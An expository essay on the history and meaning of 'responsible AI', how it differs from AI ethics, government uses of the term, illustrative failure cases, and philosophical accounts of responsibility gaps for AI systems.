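# Responsible AI: how it reaches beyond AI ethics and how it is put into practice

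## What the term "responsible AI" refers to and where it came from

The term "responsible AI" refers to the effort to build and use artificial intelligence in ways acceptable to the people and societies it affects. Companies use the term for their internal rules and the staff who apply them, governments use it for policies and funding programmes, and academics use it for a field of study that draws on computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences. The phrase spread only after 2017, though the concerns behind it go back to the early decades of computing.

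Most of the basic vocabulary can be explained with one example, in which a shopper's bank card is declined because the bank's software scored the payment as likely fraud. That software is an AI system, meaning a computer system that derives an output, such as a score, a recommendation or a piece of text, from the inputs it receives. Here it uses a rule learned from past payments rather than one written by a programmer. The company that built the software is the developer, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. A bank with its own engineers could be both. The shopper is neither, and had no say in the bank's decision to buy the software.

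The life cycle of the system runs from the first idea through design, training, testing, release and monitoring to retirement. During design, somebody chose a target, perhaps to minimize either the money lost to fraud or the number of honest customers turned away. During training, the developer fitted the system to old payment records. After release, the bank may or may not check whether the software keeps refusing the same sort of innocent customer. So the refusal at the till may result from a decision that someone at another company made years earlier.

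### From computer ethics to a company label

The philosopher Walter Maner settled on the name "computer ethics" in the mid-1970s for a course he was planning for computer science students at Old Dominion University. He had first thought of "information ethics", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computer and Information Ethics*. Scholars soon disagreed about whether the subject was new. Tollon and Vallor (2025) set out the positions in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a history written for the British research programme BRAID. Maner held that computers created moral problems that would not otherwise have existed. Deborah Johnson, whose textbook *Computer Ethics* came out in 1985, thought they gave old problems a new twist. James Moor, writing in the same year, tried to explain the novelty. He argued that a computer is "logically malleable", meaning people can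 shape it to any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps in between. People therefore keep using computers in situations for which nobody has yet written a policy.

In the 1990s, much of the practical work went into professional ethics, with codes of conduct for people who write software. Donald Gotterbarn, who worked on such codes with the main computing societies, argued in 1991 that computer ethics made sense only if it was limited to actions that individual professionals control. On that view, computer ethics covers the duties of an engineer who writes a fraud detector but not those of a bank manager who buys it.

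European research policy later took a much wider view. Under the name "responsible research and innovation", writers in the early 2010s asked how a society should oversee the whole process of developing new technology. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, developed their version partly through a British research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and did not have AI in mind. René von Schomberg, another of the movement's founders, argued that responsibility for the consequences of modern innovations lay mainly in the properties of the product and less with its owners and creators. Tollon and Vallor object that this plays down the setting in which people use a product. The objection is fair, because a fraud detector that is a nuisance at a bank with a staffed telephone line is a serious problem at a bank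 without one.

The commercial success of AI drew this general concern towards the technology. In a yearly contest to label photographs, the best program was right 72% of the time in 2010, 85% in 2012 and 96% in 2015, slightly above the human average. Companies used the same methods, and scandals followed over software for recruitment, face recognition and criminal sentencing. Academics then paid more attention to the subject, with the number of articles that had both AI and ethics in their titles rising from 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020.

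The term "responsible AI" was in print by the autumn of 2017, in both academic and corporate writing. On 25 September, Dignum (2017), of Delft University of Technology, argued in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that the idea meant "more than the ticking of some ethical 'boxes'". She based it on three pillars. First, society had to prepare to take responsibility, by training researchers and settling legal questions such as who is to blame when a self-driving car injures a pedestrian. Second, machines had to become able to reason about human values. Third, people of different cultures who live and work with AI had to take part in shaping it. On 19 October, the consulting firm Accenture (2017) announced that it was joining the Partnership on AI, an industry alliance. Accenture's chief technology officer described "what we call Responsible AI" as being "fair, accountable, honest, transparent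 and human-centric" in applying the technology.

Neither text is necessarily the first to use the term. Tollon and Vallor also date it to 2017, but they describe it as a reassuring label for research at AI companies and large consultancies. Dignum's article suggests that this account is slightly too simple, and that academics were using the term for their own purposes at the same time. Companies did popularize it, though. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) date most technology companies' active engagement with the subject to 2018. Microsoft, Google and Meta all adopted the term for their principles or their teams.

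A literature on AI ethics already existed when the companies chose "responsible" over "ethical". Tollon and Vallor suggest that "ethics" invites open questions that a company may not want to ask, such as what justice requires or what a good life is. "Responsible" already sounds like praise. It can also suggest just following the right process and checklist, which engineers can do without the company hiring anyone who knows moral or political theory. This explanation is plausible, but Tollon and Vallor infer it from how the words sound and what the companies published. Their study cites nobody from the companies giving that reason.

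### Four things people call responsible AI

Tollon and Vallor found that by 2025 the term "responsible AI" had spread to four different kinds of thing: a research agenda, a governance ambition, a type of product and a community of people.

As a research agenda, responsible AI is a body of knowledge about how to make AI socially and ethically acceptable. One review of this research, by Deng and colleagues, covered 161 studies in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people in the AI industry. Its search terms included fairness, harm, ethics, bias, safety and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), which suggests how much the term covers. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

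A governance ambition is a stated aim about how an organisation or a country will control AI. Companies set such aims first, through published principles and internal reviews, and governments followed. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores countries on these ambitions using 38 indicators. Some are about AI directly, such as whether a government discloses the algorithmic systems it uses. Others record background conditions, such as the rule of law, the price of devices and the share of low-carbon energy. A country loses points if its government uses a kind of AI that the index classes as an unacceptable risk. Our shopper could not use the index to judge whether her own bank's fraud detector is any good.

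People who use the label for a product mean a system with the right characteristics, whoever made it. A bank using the term this way would ask for a responsible fraud detector much as it would ask for a safe with a fire rating. This approach involves technical standards and "assurance", which means checking systems against those standards. Tollon and Vallor point to the AI standards programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

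Finally, the responsible AI community is a loose group of researchers, company staff, officials, campaigners and artists who work in the field. Its best-known meeting place is the conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, which began in 2018 as a computer science event and had a law professor among its first keynote speakers. That year, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented their *Gender Shades* study there, showing that commercial face recognition performed worse on women and on people with darker skin, and worst on darker-skinned women. Some members of the community work on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud, while others worry most about future systems that escape human control. Both groups fit under the label, but Tollon and Vallor describe deep divides between them over priorities and methods.

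These four uses of the term are worth distinguishing because the things they describe can move in opposite directions. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in 2023, while Deng and colleagues count 37 new studies of responsible AI in industry from that year and 49 from 2024. Whether responsible AI was growing or shrinking in 2024 therefore depended on which use was meant.

### Governments and the word

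Governments took up the phrase within a few years of the companies. In 2021 the US defence department issued a memorandum on implementing responsible AI. A later strategy, according to the Department of the Air Force, set out how the defence department would integrate AI responsibly under a set of ethical principles. In 2022 a British public research council issued a funding call titled "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem", which led to the £15.9 million BRAID programme. Both governments still use the word "responsible", but they have since changed what it covers.

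The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nonetheless presented the change as the next step in "responsible AI development", and added that the institute's work "won't change".

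Whether anything left the remit is therefore in dispute. Tollon and Vallor read the renaming as a restriction that excluded earlier concerns of responsible AI, including unfair bias. Kyle's position was that the department was handling those concerns elsewhere. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department, saying that the department was dealing with bias through a funding scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and with safe and responsible adoption through its work on AI assurance. On the same day Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

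The government's wording does not quite support him. In the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of the British approach "from today", but in the statement to Parliament ten days later, security "will continue to be a driving principle". Both sides' accounts go beyond what is certain, which is that since February 2025 bias and freedom of speech have been explicitly outside the institute's remit, while one of the older safety concerns has stayed. The letter and the statement both mention risks that come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without using the word "responsible".

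The American change was blunter. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy as a memorandum from its secretary. One paragraph is headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", followed by the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it the secretary rules out AI models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and says that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department. He also wants models free of any usage policy (an AI company's rules on what customers may not do with its product) that could limit lawful military applications. Officials had 90 days to make benchmarks of "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI, and 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. They also had to bring all existing AI guidance into line with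 the memorandum.

The paragraph that promises to clarify "responsible AI" doesn't clearly define it, and the term appears only in the heading in the whole memorandum. Defense One (2026) reported the phrase as one of the "blockers" that the strategy sets out to remove. That goes somewhat beyond the text, which lists blockers such as data sharing, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. But the report was broadly right, because testing and certification are a large part of what other people mean by responsible AI, and the secretary writes elsewhere in the memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of systems that do not quite do what their users intend.

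The memorandum and the index by Adeleke and colleagues, published in the same year, use "responsible AI" in very different ways. The index gives countries points for policies on gender equality and on cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, whereas the memorandum treats such commitments as something to remove from responsible AI.

### A working definition

Researchers' current definitions are closer to each other. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as quoted by Whittaker in *AI adoption*, describes responsible AI as practices and governance mechanisms designed to ensure that AI systems are "safe, fair, and beneficial" and "perform as intended". Adeleke and colleagues base their definition on human rights. They define responsible AI as the design, development, deployment, adoption and governance of AI in ways that respect those rights, protect people from harm, promote inclusion and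 serve the public good. Both definitions are about what people and institutions do, and neither includes Dignum's machine that reasons about ethics.

The phrase "perform as intended" weakens the first definition, because a fraud detector can do exactly what its developer intended and still be unjust if the intention was bad. The second definition ties the term to one moral framework, which not everyone who uses the term accepts. Responsible AI can be defined without either, as the set of practices and governance meant to make AI systems and the organisations behind them safe, fair, beneficial and accountable.

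The word "meant" is important here because a bank can follow every such practice and still refuse the wrong customers. The definition also doesn't specify who decides what counts as fair or beneficial, and the January 2026 memorandum shows that a government may decide this very differently from a human rights researcher. It leaves open whether the developer or the bank must answer to the shopper, and whether being responsible can sometimes mean not building the system. Even the relation to ethics is unsettled. Tollon and Vallor write that AI ethics has "a far broader remit" than responsible AI, but elsewhere they write that responsible AI must address questions wider than ethics and legality.

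## Whether responsible AI is wider than AI ethics

People use the term "AI ethics" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means checking one AI system, or one use of a system, against moral principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. In the broad sense, it means all moral inquiry about AI, including questions about justice, power and what AI is for. At the bank, someone doing AI ethics in the narrow sense would check whether the fraud detector refuses immigrants more often than other customers, while someone doing it in the broad sense might ask why a private company should be able to stop a person buying food. Tollon and Vallor presumably mean the broad sense when they write that AI ethics has the broader remit, since few people would say that of a fairness check.

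### Three kinds of AI ethics

Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, divides the field more finely, starting with a distinction between an AI system's functional and structural characteristics. The functional characteristics are what the system does: its output, such as a fraud score, and the goal the output serves, such as stopping theft. The structural characteristics are how people made it: the training data, the learning method, the resulting model and the procedures the developers followed.

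Ratti uses the term "ethics and AI" for comparing what a system does with moral or political commitments a society already has. This comparison requires little technical knowledge, because the only question is whether the system's output or goal conflicts with something like human rights. One of Ratti's examples is the EU's AI Act, which bans some systems because of their goals.

"Ethics in AI" tries to build such commitments into the system's structure. Much of this work is engineering, and it typically produces statistical measures of fairness and techniques for protecting privacy. One well-known case is the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica and the software's maker disagreed about whether it discriminated because they disagreed about which measure of fairness was right.

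"Ethics of AI" studies how a system and the practices around it change each other. A program that recommends articles may cut its users off from opinions they don't share, but nobody could predict this from the software alone, because it also depends on where else those users get their news.

"Ethics in AI" falls under the narrow sense, "ethics of AI" requires the broad sense, and "ethics and AI" falls partly under each. An ethicist who checks a fraud detector's output against a list of principles is working in the narrow sense, but one who objects to a system's goal has gone beyond it, even if both started from the same principles.

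Ratti also warns that critics often judge one kind of AI ethics by the aims of another. Comparisons with responsible AI could make the same mistake, since responsible AI could cover more than ethics in AI without covering more than ethics.

### Rival definitions of responsible AI

Researchers use the term "responsible AI" too inconsistently for their usage to settle whether it is wider than AI ethics. In *Unravelling Responsible AI*, Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues examined 12 literature reviews published between 2021 and May 2024, five of which gave no definition of the term. Across the reviews, authors used it as a synonym for ethical or trustworthy AI, as a component of them, or as an umbrella term for principles such as fairness and privacy. The word "responsible" had five meanings: being accountable when something goes wrong, a company's commitment to society, a set of practices,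 sensible use by the public, and the motives people have for following the principles.

In *Towards a Definition of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen found even fewer. Only five of the 254 papers they collected from 2020 and 2021 explicitly set out what "responsible" AI involves. The low count is less surprising given that they searched for papers mentioning privacy together with ethics, trust or explanation, not for the word "responsible".

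Göllner and colleagues define responsible AI as human-centred, trustworthy, ethical, explainable, privacy-preserving and secure, which makes ethics one of six parts. But this result follows from how they sorted the terms. They put fairness, accountability, dignity and sustainability under ethics and kept privacy and explainability separate, although they also describe explainability as a significant ethical problem. If privacy and explainability also count as ethics, much of the difference in scope between responsible AI and AI ethics disappears.

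Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, define a responsible AI system as one that people can audit and for which somebody is accountable, from design through to use, in line with its specifications and the regulations of its field. They treat trustworthy AI as the wider idea, a "global paradigm" that includes law but adds technical requirements such as robustness, explainability and fairness. They write that responsible AI emphasizes ethical as well as legal use, but their formal definition does not mention ethics. A bank could meet that definition by keeping good records, naming somebody to answer for its fraud detector and obeying banking law.

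*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) also treats trustworthy AI as the top-level concept. Ethical AI, which emphasizes values such as justice, and responsible AI, which emphasizes accountability and governance, are both dimensions or "enablers" of trustworthy AI, so neither contains the other in this scheme.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the broadest definition. It expands the short definition quoted earlier (AI that is safe, fair and beneficial and performs as intended) into 14 dimensions in three layers.

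| Layer | What it concerns | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Core function and behaviours | What AI systems should achieve | Validity and reliability; privacy; data stewardship; fairness and bias; transparency and auditability; explainability; autonomy and human agency; environmental sustainability; factuality and truthfulness |
| System integrity and risk controls | How people manage risks | Security; safety; robustness |
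| Governance, accountability and enforcement | How responsibility, oversight and redress work | Accountability and liability; human oversight and contestability |

Ethicists in the narrow sense usually check much of the first layer. The main exception is validity and reliability, which means that developers set an acceptable level of performance for a particular purpose and show that the system reaches it. The other two layers are mostly about engineering and management. Contestability, for instance, means that people can challenge a decision and get redress.

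The examples do not always include the people affected. For explainability, Stanford HAI describes a fraud detector that explains its decisions to investigators and merchants, without mentioning the cardholder. None of the 14 dimensions covers whether a system's purpose is just, although the short definition includes "beneficial" and the safety dimension includes risks to human rights.

### The argument that responsible AI is wider

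The argument has three premises:

1. AI ethics in the narrow sense asks whether a system breaches a moral principle.
2. Some unacceptable failures do not show up as breaches of a moral principle.
3. Responsible practice has to prevent those failures too.

If all three are true, responsible AI covers more than AI ethics in the narrow sense.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that many people do work this narrowly. The paper points out that audits of AI hiring tools concentrate on the "four-fifths rule", under which no protected group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the most successful group's. The audits rarely check whether the tool can pick good employees. The paper also cites a survey of AI ethics guidelines in which few documents acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. Premise 1 doesn't describe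 everything published as AI ethics, however, since some documents go further. Stanford HAI, for example, traces its validity and reliability dimension partly to the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which looks doubtful once the list of principles is long enough. Medical ethics, from which many AI principles come, includes the principles of doing good and avoiding harm, and a determined ethicist can count almost any failure as a breach of one of them. A deeper objection is that anyone who calls a failure unacceptable is judging it by some standard, and if that standard is moral, the failure breaches a moral principle after all.

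The premise still holds because of the words "show up". A failure can be morally wrong even if a check against principles doesn't reveal it. For example, thieves may be able to fool a fraud detector by splitting one payment into two. An engineer has to test the detector to find this out, because asking whether it is fair won't reveal it.

Premise 3 follows from the working definition given earlier, which requires AI to be safe and beneficial as well as fair, but not from the definition by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, under which a failure matters only if the specifications or regulations rule it out. The premise also can't be taken literally, since no practice prevents every failure. A reasonable version would require an organisation to look for such failures and answer for the ones it misses.

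With those amendments, the argument shows that people practising responsible AI have to look for more kinds of failure than a narrow ethical check would find. But it does not apply to AI ethics in the broad sense, on which the opposition is based.

### The view that ethics is wider

Some writers in bioethics instead treat responsibility and trust as parts of ethics. In their view, "responsible AI" too often comes to mean only compliance (legal defensibility, company rules and somebody to hold accountable), and "trustworthy AI" only technical quality. A system can meet both standards and still treat people unjustly. They add that technology develops faster than the law, so there will always be harmful things that a company may legally do, and only moral reasoning can show why it shouldn't.

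The point about the law is sound, but the evidence is mixed on whether responsible AI amounts only to compliance. The definition by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues fits that description well, and the organisations in a survey reported by Stanford HAI fit it up to a point. In 2025, 60% of them cited the EU's data protection law as an influence on their responsible AI practices, and only 12% said that no regulation influenced them, down from 17% a year earlier. But an organisation can take account of the law and still do more than it requires, and several of the 14 dimensions, such as environmental sustainability, go beyond what most legal systems require of AI.

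This view shares a weakness with the argument it opposes, because each side compares its own idea at its best with the other idea at its most routine. The complaint that responsible AI is *too often* mere compliance is about how people practise it, just as the narrowness of hiring audits comes from how auditors work.

### The choice of adjective

The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates prefers the word "responsible" for reasons that have little to do with how much the term covers. Lynch (2022) interviewed him and the philosopher Cansu Canca, with whom he chaired an AI ethics advisory board, for *What is the Difference Between AI Ethics, Responsible AI, and Trustworthy AI?* Both objected to "ethical AI" because it suggests a machine with moral intentions. Baeza-Yates objected to "trustworthy AI" because AI does not work all the time, so asking people to trust it is misleading. He said that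 a hundred years ago he would have been worried by anyone selling tickets for "trustworthy aviation". Canca objected to the term because trust is an outcome, and said developers should concentrate on the system rather than on the feeling it produces.

Responsibility is also a human trait, but Baeza-Yates argued that the law has already extended it to institutions. In his PyCon DE talk, *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*, he gave the example of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI is responsible. Baeza-Yates (2026) repeated the case against the other two adjectives in *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, at a workshop in Washington. He also listed automated discrimination, pseudoscience and human incompetence as forms of irresponsible AI. A check for fairness, privacy and transparency could easily miss the last two.

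These are good reasons not to call a machine ethical, but they don't apply to the term "AI ethics", which refers to something people do. "Responsible AI" has the same flaw as "ethical AI", as Canca admitted to Lynch, because people could take it to mean that the AI itself bears some responsibility. The legal reason is the strongest, since it draws attention to somebody who can be held liable.

Sifakis (2026) is much harsher on the term in "The Responsible AI Mirage", a section of *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. In his account, responsible AI concerns the conditions under which people develop, deploy and use AI systems, and ethical AI concerns whether AI-related decisions and practices conform to ethical principles. He objects that researchers try to establish responsibility from a system's behaviour. He argues that responsibility also requires knowledge of the relevant norms, reasoning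 about consequences, and institutions that determine who must answer for what. Punishment means nothing to a machine, so responsibility for the harm it causes has to stay with the people and organisations behind it.

The mirage is the idea of a responsible machine, which Canca and Baeza-Yates also reject. Sifakis makes a more radical claim, that many articles on AI ethics present safety failures as ethical ones. When Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognize a truck and the driver died, the car had not made an ethical decision. A chatbot that produces racist remarks may violate safety requirements, but the remarks alone don't show that it chose to break a moral rule. He adds that nobody would call a process scheduler (the program that shares out a computer's processor time) unethical for sharing the time unfairly.

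If Sifakis is right, many failures fall outside ethics, and premise 2 is easily true. But he gets this result by requiring that an ethical violation be a decision the system makes knowingly. AI ethics in the narrow sense doesn't require this. Buolamwini and Gebru showed that face recognition worked worst on darker-skinned women without having to show that the software meant to discriminate. Sifakis also accepts that the Tesla accident may raise ethical questions about design, deployment and supervision, which are the questions most AI ethicists would ask about it.

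### A tool that does not work

Suppose the bank buys a fraud detector that flags payments at random, and a clerk checks each one before the bank refuses anyone. No customer loses anything. The software uses only the payment data, and the bank is open about using it. An ethicist checking for fairness, privacy and transparency would approve it. It would do especially well on fairness, because random selection flags members of every group at the same rate. But the detector is useless, and the bank wrongly believes that it is detecting fraud.

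Raji and colleagues argue that the ethicist in such a case has skipped the question of whether the product works. In their view, people can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a working product, but a product that does not work should not be on the market. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology's failure caused harm. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what the product could do.

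Most of their examples are more morally troubling than the random fraud detector. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly accused people of unemployment benefit fraud in more than 20,000 cases, and one of the accused had to file for bankruptcy. That is plainly an injustice as well as a malfunction. These cases therefore don't establish that malfunction and moral wrong are separate, but they do suggest that people who assume a system works will look for its harms in the wrong place.

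AI has become far more capable since 2021, and the share of products that fail may well have changed, but greater capability does not help with an impossible task. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on inferring criminality from people's faces "with no racial bias". Raji and colleagues count this among the tasks no AI can perform, because there is no plausible connection between a face and a criminal character, so even a system without racial bias would fail.

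Policy writers have since taken up the subject. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the classification of failures in discussing general-purpose AI that does not do what people expect. The AI Index lists validity and reliability as its first dimension.

This case favours responsible AI over ethics in the narrow sense. Ethics in the broad sense can deal with it, since the seller of the random fraud detector was either dishonest or incompetent, and both are moral faults in someone who sells software to a bank. But somebody has to test the software before anyone can know of the fault, and testing software is not moral inquiry.

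### A tool that follows the rules

Those who think ethics is the wider idea have their own example. A drug company uses AI to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The tool works as specified and breaks no law, but it favours patients with complete medical records. People who seldom see a doctor have patchy records, so the tool leaves out groups already under-represented in trials, and the company learns less about how the drug affects them.

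Ratti discusses a similar real case, a widely used algorithm for predicting health risks that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It rated Black patients as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. The algorithm used past spending on health care as a stand-in for illness, which works only for people who can get health care. It still appeared well calibrated across races, so it could have passed a routine statistical check.

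Under Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' definition, the recruitment tool could count as responsible if neither its specifications nor the regulations for trials cover representation. They could still object to it under trustworthy AI, which includes fairness. Under Stanford HAI's definition, the tool fails because the fairness dimension includes preventing unjustified systematic disadvantage to groups. The case therefore counts against responsible AI only where the term means compliance.

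A narrow ethical check could also catch the problem, as long as its list includes fairness and the checker compares the recruits with everyone who has the disease. A checker who compared them only with the other patients whose records are complete would find nothing wrong. Choosing the right comparison takes some knowledge of patients and clinics, the sort of knowledge that Ratti assigns to ethics of AI.

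### A system that should not exist

The third case is a well-governed system with an unjust purpose. The best-known example is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), about a fictional company that turns elderly people into food. An algorithm finds people over 60 with few social ties, and drones collect them. The narrators, posing as helpful researchers, then improve the system according to the principles of fairness, accountability and transparency.

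The engineers find that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but only 11.2% of Black cisgender women. After they add more data, the rate for Black cisgender women rises to 51.1%, while the rate for white cisgender men stays the same. This makes the system fairer by killing more people. For accountability, each victim gets ten seconds to object and can speak to a human operator. For transparency, the drone reads out the variables behind the decision. Keyes and colleagues write that the remaining fault is "that they're making people into sausage", even though the system now satisfies all three principles.

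That satire is aimed at AI ethics in the narrow sense. Its sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), is aimed at something closer to responsible AI. The business has added certification, an appeals process, ways to opt out and a model that adapts to the values of 32 communities. It measures success by how closely its kill rate for each group matches the rate the community prefers. The certificate depends on a set of test scenarios that, in the narrators' words, "does not measure moral correctness". Hong and colleagues argue that treating values as a technical problem is not enough if harmful systems can still get through, though they say in a note that they do not think all attempts to give AI human values are bad.

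The satire works as a counterexample because it describes a system that passes every check on a respectable list and is still monstrous. It is not evidence of what practitioners would approve, and any compliance officer would object to a system that murders people. A less extreme case shows the difficulty more clearly. Suppose a government passes a law requiring the police to track members of a peaceful opposition party, and an agency builds an accurate, secure and auditable system to do it, with an office for appeals. This system is responsible under the definition by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, since it complies with the applicable regulation. Under Stanford HAI's scheme, the harm to civil rights and to the political system would count against it, but its accuracy, security and robustness would count in its favour, even though they make the tracking more effective and therefore more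 harmful to the opposition.

The decisive objection to the system is to its goal. Ethics in the broad sense includes such objections, and so does the part of Ratti's "ethics and AI" that covers goals as well as outputs. A law can also include them, as the EU's AI Act does by banning social scoring by governments. But somebody had to argue that social scoring was wrong before there could be a rule to comply with.

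### More activities or deeper reasons

Responsible AI is wider than AI ethics in the sense that it covers more activities, but ethics is wider in the sense that it gives deeper reasons. Somebody has to test the fraud detector, protect it from intruders, keep the records and deal with the shopper's complaint, and a philosopher could spend a career on AI ethics in the broad sense without doing any of this. But anyone who keeps asking why the bank should do this work will eventually reach a moral answer, or the answer that the law requires it, which raises the question of whether the law is right. Similarly, running a hospital involves many more activities than medical ethics does, yet medical ethics could examine anything in the hospital. The two statements by Tollon and Vallor can therefore both be true, although they seemed to contradict each other.

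This reading resolves most of the dispute, but it still matters which idea an organisation treats as part of the other. Canca and Baeza-Yates told Lynch that AI ethics is a component of responsible AI, the part concerned with what the right thing to do is. An organisation can trade one component against another, and will often have to. Stanford HAI reports that gains in privacy can reduce fairness, that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and that no framework exists for handling these trade-offs. Adding more dimensions to the list would not help, because deciding how much privacy to give up for how much fairness takes a moral judgement. A company that treats ethics as one item among many has no obvious place to make that judgement.

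The difference is greatest when the objection is to a system's purpose. If ethics is one component of the agency's responsible AI programme, the system for tracking the opposition scores badly on that component and well on several others. Those good scores are irrelevant if the whole programme is subject to ethics, in which case the agency should not build the system.

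## Who answers for an AI system, and for what

When the shopper complains about her declined card, the bank can blame the company that built the fraud detector, the company can blame the payment records the bank supplied, and both can say the software made the decision. These claims may all be true, but they don't settle who owes her an apology, who owes her money or who has to stop it happening again, because these are different kinds of responsibility.

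### Five senses of one word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the senses of "responsible" in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning he had a duty to protect them. He drank every night and lost the ship, so he was responsible for the deaths, meaning he was to blame. A civil court held him responsible for the losses, meaning he was liable to pay. He insisted that the winter storms were responsible, meaning only that they had caused the wreck. He had never been a responsible person, meaning a conscientious one.

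All five senses apply at the bank.

| Sense | Example at the bank | Direction | What it can apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing something | The software's score led to the refusal | Back | Anything, including a machine |
| Being blameworthy | A manager knew about wrongful refusals and ignored them | Back | People, and arguably organisations |
| Owing compensation | The bank repays what the refusal cost the shopper | Back | People and organisations |
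| Holding a duty | An employee must review refused payments every week | Forward | People and organisations |
| Being conscientious | Staff look for errors that nobody told them to look for | Forward | People, and organisations by extension |

Cause, blame and compensation concern past events, while duty and conscientiousness concern what someone should do from now on. Most of what companies call responsible AI concerns future conduct, whereas public arguments about accidents are mostly about what has already happened. The two are connected because people usually blame whoever neglected a duty, so if nobody had the duty, it may be hard to find anyone to blame.

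Responsibility also has to be owed to someone. Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, describes it as a relation between a subject who answers, an object the subject answers for, and an authority that can enforce the answer. The relation normally also includes rules to judge by and a sanction or reward. The bank, for example, might have to answer to a financial regulator for its refusals. The regulator would judge them under banking law and could fine the bank. A company that only promises to be responsible has not identified an authority that can enforce the promise.

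A machine can cause harm, but to be a subject in Stahl's sense it would need awareness, an understanding of its position, rationality, the power to change things and the ability to react to reward or punishment. A fraud detector fails this test. The newest AI agents come closer, since they can reason about their situation and developers train many of them with rewards. But an agent owns nothing it could use to pay a victim, and no court can hold it accountable. A legislature could change that by making AI systems legal persons, as companies are, but someone would still have to provide the money for compensation.

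Companies can hold duties and pay damages. Philosophers have long disputed whether a company can be blameworthy separately from its managers and staff, although in many countries prosecutors can charge a company with a crime.

### Many hands and missing culprits

Blame is the hardest sense of responsibility to apply to software, and the difficulty is older than machine learning. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) summarizes. Three are that people treat bugs as inevitable, that they blame the computer, and that companies own software without accepting liability for it. The best known is "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that no single person seems to have done or known enough to be at fault.

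Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. Several programmers and executives had a part in the design, so it was difficult to say who was to blame.

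In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a deeper problem, which he called the responsibility gap. He started from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control and, to some extent, predict. A machine that learns during use may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, even in principle. He reasoned that neither of them is then responsible for that behaviour, and the machine can't be responsible either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. This differs from the problem of many hands, where a sufficiently patient investigator might still find the people responsible.

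People can be responsible for an AI system's behaviour even if they could not predict it. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground is at fault for doing so, even though they can't know whether it will bite. Similarly, a bank that let its fraud detector retrain itself every night without checks would be to blame for taking that risk, even if nobody could have foreseen that it would start refusing nurses on night shifts.

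This reply doesn't remove every gap. A bank might take all reasonable precautions and still wrong a customer, and then perhaps nobody is to blame. But the customer can still get compensation if the law imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm regardless of fault.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci extended the idea in 2021, arguing that there are at least four gaps:

- A culpability gap, in which nobody is fairly to blame for a harm. This is close to Matthias's original problem.
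- A moral accountability gap, in which the people using a system can no longer understand or explain what they themselves are doing with it, such as a bank clerk who can only tell the shopper that "the computer said no".
- A public accountability gap, in which citizens can't get an explanation from a public body that uses AI to make decisions about them.
- An active responsibility gap, in which engineers and others don't know their duties towards the people a system affects, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out.

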